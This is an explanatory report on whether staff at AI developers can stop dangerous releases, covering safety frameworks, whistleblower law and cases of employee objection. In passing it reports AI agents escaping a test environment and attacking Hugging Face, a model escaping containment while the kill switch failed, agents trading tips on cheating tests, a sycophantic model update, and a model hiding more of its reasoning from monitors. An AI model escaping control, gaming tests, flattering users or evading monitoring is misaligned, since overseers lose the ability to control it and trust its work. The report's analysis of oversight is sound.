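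## What powers the staff of AI developers have

Safety committees in union coal mines can close a dangerous section. Few people at an AI developer can similarly stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or block a model's release. Most staff can only report a concern. How much that achieves depends on what the company has promised, who hears the report, and whether anyone outside the company can act on it.

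Researchers disagree about how far the experience of older industries applies to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. It recommends senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older industries learned gradually from accidents, which AI developers may be unable to do if a serious accident is irreversible. That would make early objections more valuable but also harder to prove.

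### Written limits

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger similarly had no minimum temperature in NASA's launch rules to cite.

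The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But employees need a clear document to hold a company to its promises.

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company still makes some firm promises, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and maintaining its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. If the company missed a report, an employee could easily point that out.

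It would be much harder to show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation helps to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is demanding because it means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two.

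In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace steady, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. An engineer alarmed by how much research the models were doing could therefore be right about the danger but unable to show that the company had reached its own limit. In February, in a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

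### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. This may amount to a veto, but the policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It also has no equivalent of NASA's rule that technical authorities must be funded separately from the programmes they check.

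The rest of the safety staff can only advise. Experts draft the risk report, and the two decision-makers receive it with criticism from the experts' colleagues. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally receive both after the decision. They would still learn that the company's experts had objected, whereas NASA's senior managers were not told of the Thiokol engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

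The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk because other companies' models already pose the same dangers. The trust can also demand an outside review. The reviewers can publish their criticism but can't block a model.

It is less clear who decides at OpenAI. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. In early August the company slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. It did not say who made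 that decision.

TNW gives a reasonable argument for putting risk specialists inside the teams that build models, where they can see problems sooner. But these specialists risk depending on the managers whose products they might delay, as NASA's safety staff did before the loss of Columbia.

Anthropic has also shown restraint. In November 2026 it activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions show that companies can hold models back, but they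 don't show that staff could have forced them to.

Other developers have promised less. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without giving details, and the median score was zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, after this comparison, and other companies may have changed theirs since.

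### Whether a concern reaches the board

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), says employees can raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy with a manager, with several departments, or through an anonymous hotline that opened in April 2024. The policy forbids retaliation. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues may also be shared" with the board's audit committee.

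The word "may" gives people below the board a lot of discretion over what directors hear. Those four teams would probably also need help judging whether a model was dangerous. As happened at Boeing, someone might answer a technical concern with a reassurance that nobody had tested.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and to update the board quarterly on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

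In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy. This could help people who are suspicious but unsure, like the workers at Chevron's refinery who doubted the plan for the leaking pipe.

But this channel is for breaches of the policy. Boeing's reviewers set aside concerns about MCAS because they found no violation of a requirement, and an engineer who thinks Anthropic's policy permits something dangerous could get a similar answer. The engineer could instead object in the internal feedback on a risk report, but would need to see the evidence. In July Anthropic stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, saying some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It now promises the complete reports to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get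 a version with minimal redactions.

### What the law protects

Many of AI staff's worries are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that American whistleblower protections for private employees mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who warns the government that a lawful release is dangerous may therefore have no protection.

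*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. California passed SB 53 later that year. The table compares that law with the European rules and a bill before the US Congress.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
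| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Most other staff, and smaller dangers that break no rule |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the Act | Dangerous decisions that comply with the Act |
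| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees, and contractors too in a version attached to the defence bill | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Possibly some outside evaluators, and breaches of state AI laws |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a safety researcher thinks a model could help someone kill 20 people by poisoning a water supply, that danger alone does not meet the threshold. An engineer who works on making a model faster and happens to notice that it can evade monitoring is probably not covered by the law's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for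 them.

SB 53 makes it harder to keep a board uninformed. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and share those employees' reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This limits the discretion in OpenAI's policy, at least for reports the law covers.

The law also makes some broken promises illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. But Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53 where those laws require something different from its scaling policy. An employee who caught the company breaking the scaling policy would still have to show that it had broken a promise in the framework it published to comply with the law, or some other rule, because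 breaking the scaling policy alone might not be illegal.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the risks these models pose. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their risk-management frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If a company punishes someone who has reported a breach, the EU's whistleblower directive requires the company to prove that it acted for another reason. This protection may be of little use to staff who work in California.

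The EU also has much more power over the companies. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can tell it to withdraw a model. TNW reports that OpenAI's revenue has passed $40 billion a year, so the maximum European fine would be about $1.2 billion. OpenAI takes in California's $1 million fine in about 13 minutes, though California could fine a company for several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the money. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before release, whereas American law requires approval for a new drug.

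The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report dangers that are not yet illegal. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and companies could not use employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. The bill went to the Senate's labour committee, and PolicySoup (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*) still lists it there.

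In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment can become law only if the final text includes it. Grassley's own bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the congressional term ends in January 2027.

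In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test models, who may be among the first to see a danger. It could also leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override those laws for three years. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its protections, staff could be less protected than they are now.

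### Bargaining power

AI researchers have some power that does not depend on policy or law, because few people can do their work and rival companies want to hire them. TNW reports that at least seven OpenAI researchers moved to Meta in 2025, and that OpenAI recruited the head of its Preparedness team from Anthropic. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous release may find another job quickly, which many refinery operators could not do. If several hard-to-replace staff threatened to leave together, managers might take the threat more seriously than an anonymous report.

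When staff can easily leave, objections from within can also weaken, as Hirschman's account implies. The project can continue without the people who resign, and a researcher who joins a competitor may speed up development there.

Staff may also have a lot of money at stake. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement never to criticise it, and risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million. That was 85% of his family's wealth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report concerns about AI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

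Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Employees may find it hard to tell which disclosures are protected, because test results that show a model is dangerous may also be commercially valuable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed its prospectus by late October 2026. Before a public sale, employees have a strong reason to avoid anything that might lower the share price. Once they can sell their shares, they can better afford to resign. A listing might also give them a new legal argument, since a company that tells investors it is keeping a safety commitment while breaking it may be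 violating securities law. OpenAI's policy confirms that employees can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Employees who raise concerns anonymously risk being identified. AIWI collected 16 cases from a single year in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists. One case concerned OpenAI's security team, which had reportedly given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents and used it to work out which employees had seen information that appeared in the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm its accounts.

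Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This is a sensible precaution against spies and misbehaving AI systems, and the logs might one day prove an objector right. But employees who know that AI is monitoring their work may be more reluctant to gather evidence for a regulator.

Using AI for research could weaken the staff's influence. Researchers can influence a company by threatening to leave because it needs them, but Anthropic has defined a threshold at which a model could replace all of its researchers. By then, a mass resignation might barely slow the company, just when its models were most dangerous. Fewer people would also understand the work well enough to notice a problem.

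Some employees might become more important, though. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems capable of doing most of the research might also manipulate the evidence about their own safety. A company that took this seriously would need trusted people to check that evidence. It could not easily go ahead if they refused to vouch for the evidence, but they would have real power only if the company had to get their approval.

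### Whether one company's restraint is lost to competitors

Even if staff persuade their employer to stop, competitors may carry on. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards whether or not competitors do the same. It argues that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research and influence policy.

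Whether this is right depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through their own mistakes. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 5.9%. But if the remaining companies become more reckless and each one's risk rises to 3%, the total is about 8.7%, which is worse than if no company had stopped. If the danger is instead that criminals will misuse whichever capable model they can get, one company's restraint may make no difference while similar models are available elsewhere.

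Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible in some cases, but managers can use it too easily, because every company can make it at the same time and treat the others' conduct as a reason to continue. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

Anthropic has tried to limit this with conditional promises. It says it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risks. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

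This means anyone who wants to use these promises to delay a model faces a difficult burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had to show that their own booster would fail, whereas Anthropic's staff might have to show what other companies were secretly building. The staff could still ask for a pause on other grounds, since the policy lets the company pause whenever it chooses, but they could not claim that these promises required one.

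Companies in other industries also face pressure from competitors. Boeing redesigned the 737 in a hurry because of a new Airbus, but both manufacturers needed regulators' approval before airlines could fly their aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation and writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back. If a law set the same limit for every developer, managers would have less reason to reject a staff objection for fear that a competitor might go ahead. Under a national law, they would still worry about developers abroad.

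## What happened when staff of AI developers objected

Staff at OpenAI and Google have objected to their employers' decisions many times since 2018, and a few of those objections changed something. There is less evidence about these cases than about Challenger or the 737 MAX, because no inquiry like the Rogers Commission has questioned the people involved and published their answers. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, company statements and the objectors themselves. Journalists, like accident investigators, also tend to look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong.

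### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a review published that May, the company disclosed that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the model had done well on automated tests and users who tried it seemed to like it. The company admitted that this was "the wrong call".

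According to the review, the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had no test for before the launch. Like Boisjoly, they couldn't quantify their concern, but they had much less evidence than he did. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good.

The evidence that the company overruled a sound objection is unusually good, because the company said so itself. Being wrong was also less risky because the company could withdraw the update within days.

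### Whether to tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some of them wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

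OpenAI said the user's activity had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It later loosened the standard and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new one.

The employees were right to worry about this user, but nobody knows what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. OpenAI also had a reason to set a high standard for reporting users. If one in 1,000 people who describe violence to a chatbot goes on to attack someone, reporting all of them would send the police after 999 people who never attack anyone for every one who does. But requiring the danger to be imminent ruled out most reports that would have left time to investigate.

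### E-mails about monitoring

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a New York Times report based on the messages. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

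An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had channels for reporting them, but needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report (杨, 2026). The summary also says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most everyday security decisions, with little involvement from the chief executive, Sam Altman.

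If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case of an AI developer overruling a staff objection, because executives who could have acted on the warning rejected it to keep to a schedule. But the Times published its report after the break-in, and it is unclear how specific the e-mails were or how many other warnings the executives were receiving.

Better monitoring would have taken a lot of computing power. After the break-in, OpenAI set up a system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It estimated that the system would need about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). The two employees may have wanted something that needed less.

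Heeding the e-mails would probably have shortened the July attack, but might not have prevented it. The attack lasted about 60 hours, so an alarm within 30 minutes could have made a big difference. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Even after an alarm, however, OpenAI might not have been able to stop the model. On 20 September another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

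Some employees also said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about an earlier incident. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not quite address the allegation, which was about executives. It also said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them.

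### Google and military work

The best-known staff victory came at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and that autumn it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

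The protest changed Google's decisions but did not keep AI out of drone surveillance, because other companies carried on with Project Maven. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He has said that the world has become more dangerous, that companies need to work with governments, and that the basic principle is still that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

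A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to get Google to take a similar position.

By his own account, Turner tried almost every internal route. He posted in a staff discussion channel and collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, then had lunch with Dean. In April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months.

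Google signed the deal that month, although more than 600 employees had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's decisions. Google's managers defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security on standard industry terms, and Turner resigned.

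Turner objected on safety as well as moral grounds. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google cannot read that reasoning inside an isolated military data centre, and Turner doubted that the military would have anyone trained to do so.

Turner's campaign did have some effect. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited Dean and several of the others. The New York Times reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google. Those officials also remembered that Google had dropped a contract in 2018, so the Maven protest still influenced the Pentagon eight years later.

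Turner concluded that Dean probably never threatened to resign, since the final contract contained no binding limits. This is weak evidence, because the contract would also have lacked them if Dean had made the threat and Pichai had ignored it. 刘 reports that Dean left in August to start a company with other researchers, but nothing published links his departure to the contract.

Google did turn down one military project that year. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The review seems to have succeeded where hundreds of signatures failed, perhaps because it was part of how Google decided whether to pursue a project. Leaving a contest is also much easier than refusing a large customer.

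### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's norms. The table combines the letter with their social media posts.

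| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a non-profit that examined the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the break-in; worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and board members and senior executives knew about the work |
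| Wang | Helped run a programme on making the case that models are safe | She accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI denied that it had punished the three fired researchers for speaking up. The company said they had broken "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

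This is not enough to tell who is right. Forlini (2026) points out in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave no details. An employer might keep the details private whether its reason was good or a pretext. Wang agrees that she opened a message she should not have seen, so the dispute in her case is about whether that was an accident and whether it justified dismissal.

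OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear is easier to check. Korbak says the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and dated copies of those rules could show whether he is right. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. That recommendation would probably be unnecessary if the existing rules were clear.

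All three were closely involved in checking OpenAI's work. They opposed developments that would make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's tests had found that its new model, Astra, revealed much less in its chain of thought than earlier models. The three denied leaking concerns about this to the press. Their dismissal may discourage others from objecting even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure what is allowed. OpenAI says it will keep working with outside evaluators.

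OpenAI had faced a similar dispute earlier in the year, when it fired a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### The agreement not to criticise OpenAI

OpenAI backed down in an earlier dispute about what staff could say. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had risked his shares by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, which banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed.

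Piper made the terms public in May 2024. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it had released them from the promise and would not take their shares. Kokotajlo's refusal had helped expose the terms, and current staff were asking questions too. But the timing suggests that OpenAI acted mainly because of the publicity, which makes this a better example of whistleblowing than of internal dissent. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

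### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after an internal assessment of a model's risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, confirms that the assessment contributed to the decision. The company said it was concerned because of the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

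OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Some sceptics suggested the pause was marketing, or an excuse for disappointing results.

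Neither OpenAI nor the press has credited the pause to a staff objection. Employees presumably ran the tests and may have argued for stopping, but there is no public evidence that they had to persuade anyone.

OpenAI treated this test result very differently from the e-mails about monitoring. At Chevron's refinery, managers replaced pipes when measurements showed a problem but refused when they had only expert advice. OpenAI may have done the same, since Astra's result could be compared with a written threshold. But the break-in happened between the e-mails and the pause, and could explain the change by itself.

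### Threats to leave and open letters

The most powerful collective action by an AI developer's staff aimed to reinstate a chief executive, not to raise a safety concern. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company would split, according to Fortune (2024).

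The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and OpenAI could not function without them. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. The board they opposed had a duty to put the company's safety mission ahead of its profits. The episode shows that staff can overturn a decision in days, but not that they would do so for safety when it would cost them money.

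Turner thought a threat of mass resignation would fail at Google. He guessed that Pichai would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, so he looked for a few people whom Google could not easily replace. But he saw that the company could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. If the plan needs ten people to refuse, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 11%. OpenAI's staff did not have this problem in 2023, because their threat would still have worked if 50 people had backed out. Turner tried to avoid the problem by relying on Dean alone, which left him with little leverage if Dean was unwilling.

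In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for governments to help pace automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signers were from OpenAI. The signers addressed the US government instead of their employers, and they did not threaten to quit.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Altman also promised outside evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to the access an employee has.

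The employees' letter probably influenced how the executives talked about slowing down. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term "pacing" and the letter popularised it. OpenAI then used the word in the title of its August announcement, and Amodei used "pace" in his essay's title. It is much harder to show that the letter changed what the executives wanted.

The break-in could have prompted both the letter and the executives' calls. NPR reports that it also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings attracted lawmakers' attention shortly before the executives spoke out. Executives who feared falling behind also had a reason of their own to prefer a slowdown that applied to everyone. The letter may still have helped by showing them that many of their staff would accept one. Internal messages from August and early September might show whether executives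 discussed the letter when making their decisions.

Outsiders with more power can also use public warnings from staff. In its complaint against OpenAI over the break-in, California quoted current and former employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

### Which objections concerned a written promise

Few of these objectors could point to a safety commitment that their employer was plainly breaking.

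| Episode | Was a written safety commitment at stake? |
|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Not at first; the protest led to one, which Google dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | No |
| Agreement not to criticise OpenAI, 2024 | No, though it affected who could report a broken promise |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Partly; OpenAI's published guidelines told models not to flatter users, but did not make this a condition of release |
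| Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | No; the dispute was about a rule for contacting the police |
| E-mails on monitoring, 2026 | Possibly; California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight during tests |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Yes, a pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind and its founders signed in 2018; Google's own ban had gone |
| Open letter on pacing, 2026 | No; it asked for new measures |
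| Dismissals at OpenAI, 2026 | Indirectly; the three feared for Altman's promise to outside evaluators, which OpenAI says it will keep |

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team over the next four years. The team would work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in May 2024. He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team.

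Even OpenAI's promise of computing power was difficult to enforce, because it specified an amount but no delivery schedule. When Leike left ten months after the promise was made, the company still had more than three years to fulfil it.
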